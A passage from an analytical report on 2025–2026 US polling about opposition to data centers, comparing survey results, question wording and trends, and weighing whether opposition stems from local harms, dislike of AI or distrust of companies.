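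Some of the gap may come from how the firm chose the counties. If Heatmap lists a county because people there object to a data center, a survey should find more objectors there. But the firm chose the urban and suburban contested counties in the same way, and opposition in those was not unusually high. County size may be one reason. A metropolitan county can have a million residents, most of them miles from the disputed site, whereas a large campus in a small rural county may concern everyone who lives there.

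Rural voters might also dislike data centers more than other voters, with or without a local dispute. The right comparison would be with rural voters in uncontested counties, but the survey has no separate group for them. In Pew's January results, rural residents were less worried than the country as a whole about data centers' environmental effects, which makes this explanation less likely. But Pew asked a different question, three months earlier.

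Rural voters in contested counties also don't fit the usual picture of a NIMBY. They were 11 points more likely than all voters to oppose data centers in the US, and also 11 points more likely to oppose one in their own community. If they only wanted the buildings to go somewhere else, their views of data centers in the rest of the country should be about average. A local fight may have turned them against the industry, or developers may have met resistance in these counties because residents already disliked the industry. Global Strategy Group surveyed everyone only once, so its results can't separate these possibilities.

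The same table does give some support to the local-harm explanation. Among all voters, 34% oppose data centers in the US, and opposition is 10 points higher for one in their own community. People who objected only to AI would have little reason to make that distinction. But most of the voters who oppose a data center in their community also seem to oppose data centers in the US generally.

### Comparing states

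Caltech researchers have compared larger areas using YouGov's opt-in panel. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that in the December 2025 survey, more than 60% of registered voters opposed a hyperscale data center in their local area, with little difference between regions. Opposition was similar in California, New York, Texas and Florida, although Texas has far more data center construction than Florida.

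Before answering, every respondent read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. These comparisons made little difference to the answers. The basic description may well have raised opposition in every state, but it is unlikely to explain why the states had similar results.

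Small samples are a better reason for caution. A national survey of 2,247 voters includes only about 200 Texans, which gives a margin of error of 7 points for Texas and about 10 points for the gap between Texas and a state of similar size. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. Most Texans also do not live next to a data center, so the state average reveals little about those who do.

AI use predicted people's views better than geography did. High and moderate users of AI chatbots were 20% more supportive of a local data center and 20% less likely to oppose one. That fits the AI explanation, since people who find AI useful should mind data centers less. But Clark and Halsey also found more support among younger people, who use AI more, so some of the difference may be due to age.

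Caltech's next survey, in March 2026, asked 2,187 people about bans. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that 46% supported a national or state ban, and that supporters of a state ban outnumbered opponents everywhere except Wyoming and Alabama. Support was overwhelming in Maine, Vermont, Maryland and Georgia. It was also high in Virginia, Texas and Ohio, which have many data centers, but the margin over opponents was smaller there and a sizable share of people were unsure.

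The poll's state results don't establish that familiarity makes people calmer about data centers. If the sample follows population, it includes about nine people from Maine and four from Vermont, far too few to describe either state. Georgia, with perhaps 70 respondents, is a little more informative. Pew Research Center counts fewer operating data centers there than in Ohio (94 against 166) but more than twice as many planned (141 against 57). Georgians may be reacting to what developers intend to build, but with samples this small, that is only a guess.

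### Future projects and shared power grids

Even with perfect data on where people live, a map that included planned data centers would leave out residents who only suspect that one is coming, perhaps because a farm across the road has just been sold. In the Global Strategy Group survey, 25% of voters in counties with an upcoming data center thought that one was planned or under consideration in their own community, barely more than the 20% of all voters who thought so. Expecting a data center is therefore quite different from living near a planned one, and expectation may matter more to opinion.

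The map also doesn't show where opponents succeeded, because Pew Research Center left out projects that the database marked as canceled or uncertain. That makes sense for a count of future buildings, but a family that spent a year defeating a data center half a mile away then counts as living far from one if there is no other within 5 miles. People near an operating data center live, on the whole, in places where the opposition was weak, came too late or lost. Comparing them with everyone else could understate how strongly people react when a developer arrives.

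Electricity costs spread across a whole grid, so a comparison by distance would also miss opposition that was entirely about bills. In Clark and colleagues' survey, more than 45% of respondents named electricity use as their main environmental concern about data centers, while only 5% named noise, which affects almost entirely close neighbors. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale power costs had more than doubled in residential neighborhoods with data centers. But households pay retail rates, and a utility generally charges the same residential rates across a large territory.

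## How many people oppose data centers: national polls and their trend

In May 2026, 34% of the voters in the Milltown Partners poll opposed a data center near their home. In March, Gallup had found that 71% of US adults opposed building one in their area and 27% favored it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition was growing that spring, so the May poll should have found more of it. The wording of the questions explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

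### High polls and low polls

Three other polls support Gallup's result. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) puts local opposition in April at 65%. Heatmap, whose interviews overlapped with Milltown's for six days in May, found that more than 7 in 10 voters opposed construction near where they live. In June, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found that about 65% of adults opposed a data center in their local area.

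Other polls also found results similar to Milltown's. Napolitan News Service (2026) found that only 40% of voters were opposed in early May. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that 50% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that an August survey for a technology policy think tank found 46% opposed.

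The table also includes the Global Strategy Group survey from April, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* from June, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) from the summer, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, which has the most recent figures. Quotation marks show exact wording, and the wording quoted for Rasmussen is from its June survey.

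| Poll | Field dates, 2026 | Sample | Question | AI named? | Neutral or unsure answer? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | Yes | No | 27% | 71% |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters | A data center in the local area | In one of two versions | – | 25–26% | 65% |
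| Change Research | April 3–7 | The same voters | A data center on property near their home | In one of two versions | – | 17–18% | 73–74% |
| Global Strategy Group | April 9–19 | 2,070 registered voters | Data centers in their community | – | Not sure | 35% | 44% |
| Napolitan News Service | May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters | "Would you favor or oppose a new data center being built in your community?" | No | Not sure | 49% | 40% |
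| Milltown, in Axios | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | A data center near their home | – | 28% took neither side | 38% | 34% |
| Heatmap | May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters | A data center near where they live | – | – | – | 71% |
| National Security Institute | Published June 17 | About 3,200 adults | "a new data center in your local area to support artificial intelligence" | Yes | No opinion | Under 20% | 65–66% |
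| CBS News | Published June 24 | Americans | A data center in their area | – | – | – | More than in favor |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | – | Neither | 14% | 61% |
| ITIF | August 8–12 | Americans | New data centers in their community | – | – | 26% | 46% |
| POLITICO | October | Americans | A data center within three miles of their home | – | – | – | 50% |
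| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | "If there was a proposal to build a data center in your community" | Yes | – | 35% | 57% |

### What wording can explain

Some of the differences between polls come mostly from neutral answers. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, and found 71% opposed, 27% in favor and only 2% with no opinion. Annenberg's first survey, in February and March, found 49% opposed and 21% in support, while 30% took no side. That is 22 points less opposition than in Gallup's poll from about the same time. But among people who took a side, nearly the same share were opposed in both polls, at 71 / (71 + 27) = 72% in Gallup's and 49 / (49 + 21) = 70% in Annenberg's.

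The same calculation does not bring Milltown's result into line with Gallup's, because opponents made up only 34 / (38 + 34) = 47% of the voters who took a side. Even if all 28% who took no side had opposed data centers, opposition would have been 62%, still 9 points below Gallup's figure.

Mentioning AI seems to raise opposition to data centers only slightly. Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store information and process data. Opposition to building them in the country was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it. The wording made hardly any difference to opposition to building them in the local area or near home. This is mild evidence against the idea that dislike of AI drives the opposition, because a reminder of AI should increase opposition among people who dislike it. By April 2026, though, many voters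 had probably already connected data centers with AI.

How close to home the question places the data center matters more, but it makes Milltown's figure harder to explain. In the Change Research survey, opposition was about 8 points higher for a site near people's homes than for one in their local area. Milltown asked about a site near home, yet found less opposition than Gallup, which asked about one in the local area.

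A short description of data centers can change the results more than any of these factors. Napolitan introduced them as the source of the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI, electricity or water, and more voters were in favor than against. Descriptions can also increase opposition. In November 2025, a Harvard and MIT survey on YouGov's panel, published by Harvard's Salata Institute, found 40% in support and 32% opposed. A month later, a Caltech survey, also on YouGov's panel, first described a large data center's water and electricity use and found more than 60% opposed to a hyperscale site. The difference in opposition between these two surveys is nearly as large as the one between Milltown and Gallup.

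Conditions in a question's wording can also raise support. *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* (Becker and Sagatelova, 2026) describes a poll that Third Way, a center-left think tank, began days before Gallup's. It found 43% in support and 41% opposed. But the supportive answer assumed clear rules to reimburse communities for water and electricity, while the opposing answer mentioned pollution, higher energy costs and changes to the community. Someone who would accept a data center on those terms might well have told Gallup they opposed one.

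### What remains unexplained

The 38% support in Milltown's poll is even more surprising than the 34% opposition. Annenberg's spring survey, which also let people stay neutral, found only 21% support for a local data center. Milltown may have first given voters a flattering description of data centers, as Napolitan did, or asked earlier questions that made them more favorable.

The polls may also have reached different kinds of people. Milltown's result is closer to those of Public First, the London firm that conducted the ITIF poll and the earlier POLITICO polls. In almost the same week of August, Public First found 46% opposed and Heatmap found 75%. Heatmap's pollster reached voters by text message, and people who answer political surveys that way may have stronger views than people who regularly take surveys for rewards, though this is only a guess. Opt-in panels also do not always find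 low opposition. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% opposed a data center in their community and 24% supported one.

Annenberg's survey is probably the best guide to opinion in spring 2026, because it used a randomly recruited panel and offered a neutral answer. In it, about half of adults opposed a local data center, a fifth supported one and the rest took no side. Gallup's 71% includes many people who would have chosen a neutral answer if offered one, while Milltown's 34% looks too low.

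### A fast and widespread change

Comparing a poll with an earlier one that asked the same question avoids most of these problems. The first poll in Heatmap's series, in August 2025, found 43% in support and 42% opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. A year later, 75% were opposed and more than 60% were strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

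| Series | Opposed at first | Opposed most recently | Change | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | +39 | 3.0 |
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) | +33 | 2.8 |
| POLITICO | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | +22 | 2.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | +12 | 3.0 |
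| Rasmussen Reports | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) | +5 | 1.3 |

The first four pollsters report very different levels of opposition to data centers, but all four found it rising by 2 to 3 points a month. Because they used different methods, this agreement is unlikely to be an accident. The growth may now be slowing. Heatmap's figure rose by only 4 points between May and August, and Rasmussen's increase is barely larger than chance could produce.

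Milltown's finding that the public is divided therefore describes May 2026 at best. In June, Axios wrote that opposition was "not yet a majority view," although Gallup had already found a majority in March. If answers to Milltown's question followed the POLITICO trend, opposition would have reached about 46% by October. The most recent poll, conducted by Rasmussen in mid-November, found 57% of likely voters opposed and 35% in support.

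Between March 2025 and April 2026, support for a local data center fell from 51% to about 26%, while the share with no view fell from 23% to about 9%. In net terms, lost supporters account for nearly two-thirds of the growth in opposition. Some of the new opponents had no opinion before. Change Research notes that in early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their communities.

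Opposition to building data centers anywhere in the country grew just as quickly in the same series, from 14% to 53%. This suggests that local opposition didn't rise only because people became more protective of their own neighborhoods. Opposition is still about 20 points higher for a site near home than for the country as a whole.

### Opposition grew while views of AI stayed the same

In both of its surveys, Annenberg asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 10 years. In the spring, 42% expected a somewhat or very negative effect. By the summer that share was 39%, while opposition to local data centers had risen from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds.

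With samples of this size, a change between the two surveys has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 12-point rise in opposition is much too large to be chance, but the 3-point fall in pessimism about AI could easily be. Even if pessimism actually rose, it is unlikely to have risen by more than about 2 points, which is too little to explain the 12-point rise in opposition.

The simple explanation that people turned against data centers because they were turning against AI therefore doesn't fit these four months. In the summer, at least 22% of adults, or more than a third of opponents, opposed local data centers but didn't expect AI to harm the country on balance. Many of them may still have worried about particular effects, since Annenberg's respondents were very negative about how AI would affect jobs, privacy and children's safety online.

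Dislike of AI could still explain the rise in opposition, even if that dislike didn't grow. Someone who already feared AI in March may have learned only in May that it needed enormous buildings, perhaps including one in the next town. Suppose 40% of adults were pessimistic about AI throughout. If opposition rose from 65% to 90% among them and from 38% to 42% among everyone else, total opposition would rise from 49% to 61%, as Annenberg found, without anyone changing their opinion of AI.

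Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) supports the first step of this reply. It found considerably more opposition among people who think AI is bad for society, and it found that negative sentiment about AI was growing from year to year. Annenberg's surveys don't contradict that growth, because they cover only four months. Attitudes to AI could have worsened in 2025 and affected views of data centers later.

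Annenberg's results for AI users fit the reply less well. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. If pessimists were 48 points more likely to oppose data centers, as in the example above, nonusers should have been about 12 points more opposed than heavy users. The gap was only 4 points, with 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed. The margin of error on that gap is nearly 10 points. Heavy users are also probably younger, and opposition was highest among people under 30, so age could be hiding a difference. Still, the result differs from Caltech's survey of December 2025, in which AI users were noticeably more favorable toward data centers.

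A better test would survey the same people over time. If the "target" version of the AI explanation is right, most new opponents of data centers will already have been pessimistic about AI, whereas under the local-harm explanation some optimists will become opponents too. Annenberg reports that people's earlier AI use did not predict their later opposition, so it seems to have interviewed at least some of them twice. If so, it could run this test by comparing their earlier views of AI with their later views of data centers.

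People's beliefs about the buildings themselves did change during 2026. Kennedy reports these shares of US adults who called data centers "mostly bad" in Pew Research Center's two surveys:

| Effect on | January 2026 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

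A majority in the later survey also said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center operating in their area. Concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Both findings are consistent with the local-harm explanation, because beliefs about harm rose along with opposition.

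However, these results don't test the distrust explanation, because neither Pew nor Annenberg reported a trend in trust in technology companies alongside them. Opinion worsened on all five of Pew's measures, including tax revenue, which is usually the industry's best argument. But people who come to dislike something tend to judge all its effects more harshly, whatever first turned them against it.

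### Party and region

Most of the polls that show high opposition find majorities of both parties opposed to local data centers, with Democrats more opposed than Republicans. Annenberg's summer poll found 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed. The partisan gap in strong opposition is similar, with 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed in Gallup's poll.

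POLITICO's July poll found less opposition in both camps, 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 33% among Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opposition had grown much faster among Democrats since January. Some of that gap may reflect views of Trump, who strongly supports data centers. E&E News reported that responses in an earlier POLITICO poll shifted noticeably when the question linked data centers to him.

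Gallup also found more opposition in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). Most planned data centers are in the Midwest and South, so this pattern slightly supports the local-harm explanation. But Caltech's survey found little difference between regions.

### Support for a moratorium

Some voters in the Milltown poll supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near home, so a moratorium question measures something different from local opposition. Overall, voters in the poll favored a moratorium by 49% to 16%. Heatmap asked about a nationwide halt in the same month and found majorities in favor among Democrats (66% to 19%), independents (58% to 21%) and Republicans (55% to 28%).

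Heatmap found more support for a moratorium than Milltown did, but fewer of its voters were undecided. Among voters who took a side, 75% of Milltown's supported a moratorium, compared with 78% of Heatmap's Democrats, 73% of its independents and 66% of its Republicans. The two polls therefore roughly agree about a moratorium, even though they differ by 37 points on opposition to a nearby data center. That makes it less likely that Milltown's panel was simply friendlier to the industry, unless its members tended to choose "support" whatever the question.

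State polls have found similar support. Two-thirds of Oregon voters favored a temporary block on new AI data centers in a poll that VanderHart (2026) reported in August. In New Jersey, 65% of voters backed a temporary halt to building data centers in an April poll sponsored by a construction and equipment operators' union (Friedman, 2026).

Support for a moratorium falls sharply when voters can choose rules instead. In July, Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters for ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a group that advocates AI regulation. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 57% preferred "clear rules" and 23% preferred a moratorium, while the rest chose neither or were unsure. The wording favored the rules, which came with transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, while the moratorium option would halt all new data centers and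 listed no benefits.

ARI's result and Milltown's can both be right, because many people would accept a moratorium but would rather have rules. People's answers also depend on which options a poll offers. Draeger cites another Morning Consult poll that didn't offer stricter rules as an option. In that poll, 45% wanted to stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, and 38% wanted to keep building them and increase the power supply.

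In Third Way's March poll, 48% of voters believed a temporary ban on data centers would lower electricity prices, but the ban ranked 15th of 17 proposals on that measure, well behind making technology companies pay more for their power. Third Way's Becker and Sagatelova cite this result to argue that support for a nationwide moratorium "doesn't extend far beyond the Beltway." It is weaker evidence for that than they suggest, because voters can think a ban is a poor way to cut bills and still support it to protect water supplies or slow down AI. Caltech asked about support directly that month and found 46% in favor of a national or state ban.

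ARI's poll also asked about a data center that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. Voters favored letting it go ahead by 58% to 24%. If roughly half or more of voters oppose local data centers, as most polls from that summer found, many opponents must be willing to accept one on these terms. This is some evidence against the AI explanation, because the terms do nothing to limit AI. They do address higher bills and secret deals, so the result fits both the local-harm and distrust explanations. But the poll asked voters to imagine that the company met the requirements, and in a real dispute they would have to believe that it would.

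## The reasons opponents give, and the dispute over what they mean

When pollsters ask opponents of data centers for their reasons, most cite electricity, water and the environment, and a minority mention AI. If AI is the main reason for the opposition, many opponents must be leaving it out. Commentators disagree about whether they are, and the ranking of reasons varies with how pollsters ask the question.

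### What opponents wrote for Gallup

Gallup's March 2026 phone poll found 71% opposition but did not ask people for their reasons. Gallup asked for them in April, in a web survey of 2,054 members of its panel, according to *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (Bonifield, 2026). People answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories. Jones describes the main results, while The Washington Times (2026) and the news site Zeale give most of the exact shares.

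| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%) | 50% |
| Quality of life, including traffic, land use and property values | 22% |
| Living costs, including utility bills | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |
| Economic impacts | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse, ethics and privacy | 13% |

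These shares add up to 149%, so many opponents gave reasons in more than one category. Andy Masley, a writer who thinks people often exaggerate the harms of data centers, points out that Gallup did not say how many opponents fall into both AI categories. The share of opponents who mentioned AI could be anywhere from 14%, if everyone with a specific concern about AI also expressed a negative view of it, to 27%, if nobody did both. If the two kinds of answer were independent, the share would be 1 − (0.86 × 0.87), or about 25%.

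Zeale also reports that 12% of opponents mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers, probably as part of the 14% for economic impacts. Some of them may have meant that a data center employs few people, which is unrelated to AI. Counting all 12% as AI concerns would raise the upper limit to 39%. AI is therefore an explicit reason for a minority of opponents, though possibly a large one.

The categories also don't clearly separate environmental concerns from concerns about household money. Someone who wrote that data centers use too much electricity may have been thinking of bills, blackouts or climate change, but Gallup classes energy use as a concern about resources. Even if every mention of energy was about bills, no more than 38% of opponents would have named living costs.

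Gallup's March poll provides a partial check on these answers. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and affordability of energy, with 73% of those who worry opposed and 65% of those who don't. These results fit the environmental reasons people gave in April, but the small gap on energy is slightly surprising if bills are a major cause of opposition.

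Environmental worry does not explain all of the opposition, however. In the full March results, Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Republicans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, while 39% strongly opposed one in their area. So at least 12% of Republicans were strongly opposed without worrying a great deal about the environmental impact. Gallup interviewed only 1,000 adults, so this figure is rough.

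### Why lists of reasons disagree

Suppose that 40 of 100 opponents care most about water, 35 about AI taking jobs, and 25 about electricity bills, and that everyone is at least a little worried about bills. If a pollster lets each person choose one reason, water comes first and bills come last. If people can choose as many reasons as they like, all 100 choose bills, which now come first even though nobody's opinion has changed.

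An open-ended question doesn't suggest answers to respondents, but they may not think to mention a concern they would readily have agreed to on a list.

Pollsters have used all of these formats. Issues & Insights' *Americans Fear Higher Costs, Strains On Electricity Grid, From Data Centers* (2026) describes an online poll in which 1,463 voters could pick one of six concerns. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,000 people could choose several things that would be on their minds if a company proposed a data center in their community. The table also includes Milltown's list and two polls for advocacy groups.

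| Survey | Format | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Jones | Own words, opponents only | Resource use 50%, quality of life 22% |
| Issues & Insights | Choose one | Higher electricity costs 37%, demand on the grid 21% |
| Milltown, in Bove | Choose several | Energy bills 67%, gains going to companies 59% |
| Verasight | Choose several | Energy or water prices 59%, environmental effects 50% |
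| ARI | Rate every item | Electricity bills 77%, deals without public input 77%, subsidies of unknown cost 77% |
| Climate Power | Choose between two at a time | Utility costs won 64% of matchups, energy consumption 59% |

Costs come first, or tie for first, in every survey that gave people a list to choose from. They are much less prominent in Gallup's open-ended answers. One reason may be that lists remind people of their bills. The Issues & Insights poll opened with a question about how worried voters were about rising electricity bills, which could easily have affected their later choices.

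Another reason is that Gallup's figures cover only opponents, while most of the other polls' figures cover all respondents. When Public First made people choose between concerns, resources and costs dominated, but resources mattered most to people inclined to oppose a data center. Higher bills may therefore be the most widely shared worry, while opponents stand out for their concern about water, energy and land.

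The ARI results are nearly useless for ranking concerns, because all six on the poll's list worried between 73% and 77% of voters, and the margin of error was 2 points. They show that secret deals and unexplained subsidies can worry as many people as electricity bills once a pollster mentions them. This supports the distrust explanation somewhat, although people may also find it hard to tell a pollster that a secret deal doesn't concern them.

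Concern about energy bills, the leading concern in Milltown's own poll, is not specific to AI, since an aluminum smelter that used as much electricity could cause the same worry. Some people might still find higher bills less fair when the electricity runs a chatbot than when it makes aluminum, but Milltown's list of concerns doesn't measure how many feel that way.

In a July Fox News poll, opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by 40 points. The poll asked voters for their primary reason, and *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* (Balara, 2026) reports that they cited energy use, water use and pollution. Because the question covered only the primary reason, somebody who put water first and AI a close second would count only as worried about water.

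People raise the same subjects when they answer in their own words. In the University of Virginia survey, the National Security Institute found that "water" and "power" were by far the most common words in both Republicans' and Democrats' answers. "Environment" was also common, particularly among Democrats. None of the most common words referred directly to AI, although "jobs" could refer to AI's effect on work.

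### A discussion with 100 swing voters

A list of separate concerns is a poor way to find out whether people trust anyone to deal with them. On June 2, 2026, Third Way instead held an online discussion with 100 swing voters. Sagatelova and Becker (2026) conclude in *What's in It for Me?* that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger and distrust toward large corporations and government.

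A slight majority of participants opposed data centers even if the buildings used no water and did not pass electricity costs on to households. Most supporters called data centers a "necessary evil." Several participants complained that large companies take tax breaks and then fail to deliver the jobs. Yet most participants were open to new data centers if they believed their communities would get the promised benefits, which supports the distrust explanation.

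The organizers may have encouraged this response with the videos they showed. In one, Kevin O'Leary defended an AI data center campus in Utah that he is investing in. In another, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress about the benefits of AI and data centers. Both men stand to gain from construction, so viewers had an obvious reason to doubt them. One participant said of Altman, "he's selling his own medicine."

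The O'Leary video also gives more support to the AI explanation than Sagatelova and Becker acknowledge. In it, the commentator Tucker Carlson questions whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah can justify AI's impact on other American workers. The participants, including many liberals, overwhelmingly agreed with Carlson. Their agreement is at least partly an objection to AI, although one participant explained their answer by citing how few local jobs remain after construction.

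Third Way warns that the findings cannot be extrapolated to the whole population. Even if the 100 people were a random sample of swing voters, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points, so the slight majority against data centers could easily be a minority among all swing voters.

A group of this size is much better for discovering voters' reasons than for estimating how many voters hold each one. If 3% of swing voters hold a particular view, the chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen swing voters holds it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The discussion is good evidence that some voters connect tax breaks, broken promises and higher bills in a single complaint, but weak evidence that such voters outnumber those who mainly object to AI.

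### The case for taking opponents at their word

Masley argues that opposition is mostly about data centers themselves and what people believe they do. Masley thinks people across politics want to claim the backlash for their own causes, so they look for a hidden motive that matches their opinions. Masley worries a great deal about the dangers of advanced AI and would have found it more satisfying if that worry drove the opposition.

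One argument that opponents aren't trying to punish tech companies is that people dislike the companies behind the largest data centers less than they dislike the buildings. In the polling that Masley cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Facebook is 22%, but favorable views of it still exceed unfavorable ones by 13 points. Americans also accept Amazon warehouses, which would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to reduce Amazon's power.

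This is a good argument against the idea that opponents want revenge on particular companies. It is less convincing against the distrust explanation, because a person can like Google's search engine and still doubt that Google will pay for a new power line.

People also seem to judge the industry as a whole differently from its best-known companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June poll in which 52% of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 35% were more concerned about technology companies. Masley replies to such evidence that almost any industry would poll badly with "big" in front of its name. That could explain a low rating in a single year, but it does not easily explain the increase since 2019.

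Masley attributes the backlash to years of news coverage about water and electricity, some of it misleading. One widely repeated claim is that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%. According to Masley, that number was the rise in a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. Household bills did not rise nearly that much. Still, someone who believed the claim would have had a sincere reason to oppose a data center, so showing that a worry is exaggerated does not prove that it is an excuse.

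Masley supports this account with a list of headlines from 2023 to 2025. The list shows that people could have read a lot of bad news about data centers, but Masley chose the headlines, and they do not show that the coverage changed anyone's mind.

Masley describes the essay as more speculative than usual and warns that its conclusion is convenient for someone who often defends data centers against environmental criticism. Masley also acknowledges that the polling on attitudes to AI is poor, and concludes only that the backlash isn't mainly about AI, "at least not consciously."

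Masley also retracted the essay's claim that, in one survey, support rose by 31 points when voters learned that a data center would recycle the same water for 10 years. A reader had pointed out that 31% was the share of voters who became more supportive. Some of them may have supported data centers already, so the figure is weak evidence of how many opponents changed sides.

Masley's claim that at least three-quarters of the opponents in Gallup's survey did not mention AI also needs a correction, though a smaller one. The share could be as low as 73% counting only the two AI categories, or 61% if worries about jobs also count as mentions of AI. Even so, most opponents gave reasons unrelated to AI.

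### Do distant opponents see data centers as AI?

Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch offers the opposite interpretation for some opponents. He told Bove that people who don't live near a data center now oppose data centers because they see the buildings as "the embodiment of AI" and believe that blocking them is the way to stop AI.

This may describe many campaigners well. Someone who joins a campaign against a project 500 miles away has probably thought about what stopping it would achieve. But most people whom pollsters count as opponents haven't joined a campaign like that.

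Together, the Gallup and Milltown polls give a rough idea of how many distant opponents Vila's description could fit. In Milltown's poll, 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home and 92% did not. In Gallup's, at least 61% of opponents gave no reason that could have been about AI. Even if that 61% included every opponent who knew of a data center nearby, 53% of all opponents would still be distant opponents who didn't mention AI. That is 58% of distant opponents (53 / 92).

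The calculation is approximate because it combines two polls with different questions and samples. But if people reported their reasons fairly accurately, Vila's description fits fewer than half of the opponents who don't know of a data center nearby.

The connection also seems weak in the other direction. When Fox News asked voters in June how they felt about AI, only 1% brought up preventing data centers. But voters may have just given a short answer about their feelings, so this is weak evidence against Vila.

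### Could the stated reasons hide another motive?

A more ambitious argument is that people don't really know why they oppose data centers. A data center combines AI, large technology companies, a lot of money and a big new building, and many people dislike or distrust all of these. On this view, those feelings turn people against the project, and they then settle on water or noise as reasons because those are easier to explain. If so, answering the complaint about water would change few minds.

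The best evidence for this argument comes from supporters. In the June Fox News poll, 14% of voters described AI as innovative or helpful, and 68% of that group favored a data center in their area. Since 32% of all voters were in favor, support among everyone else must have been about

(0.32 − 0.14 × 0.68) / 0.86 ≈ 26%.

That gap of 42 points is far larger than the margin of error for the enthusiastic group, which was about 8 points because the group had only about 140 people. Enthusiasm about AI predicts support very well, yet when Gallup asked supporters for their reasons, 55% mentioned jobs and only small shares mentioned the benefits of AI.

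Polls are less consistent on whether AI use is related to people's views of data centers. Most voters who used AI at least weekly favored a local data center in the Fox News poll, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found little difference between heavy users and nonusers.

Oregon's results also fit more than one explanation. VanderHart reports that 71% of voters there felt negatively about data centers and roughly 60% felt negatively about AI and chatbots. At least about 11% therefore disliked data centers without disliking AI, but the remaining 60% who disliked data centers could all have disliked AI too.

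Complaints about water may be sincere even if the two attitudes are linked. Someone who dislikes AI may be quicker to believe a story about a data center draining a town's wells, and may then sincerely worry about the wells. Masley similarly suggests that mixed opinions of AI give people little reason to check whether the bad stories are true. In that case, opinions of AI help explain why the worry spread, but protecting the wells would still remove it.

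The hidden-motive argument is also hard to disprove because it allows so many possible motives. If 40% of people dislike AI, 40% dislike technology companies, 40% dislike big money and 40% dislike new construction, and the four dislikes are independent, then 87% of people (1 − 0.6⁴) have at least one. A researcher could find a hidden motive in nearly every opponent, and in most supporters too.

The claim that water is only an excuse is worth little unless it can be tested. If it is true, people in dry places should be no more likely to mention water than people elsewhere, and opponents who come to believe that a data center will use very little water should remain opposed. The second test only works if they believe it, because someone who rejects a company's promise may care a lot about water and think the company is lying.

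The timing of the complaints counts slightly against the argument. Change Research collected written answers in March 2025, when only 26% of voters opposed a data center in their local area. Nearly a third of the substantive answers already mentioned energy demand, and people also worried about water and grid reliability. These complaints were common before opposition was, so people probably didn't invent them to justify a dislike that came later. However, a small group of early opponents could have written many of the answers.

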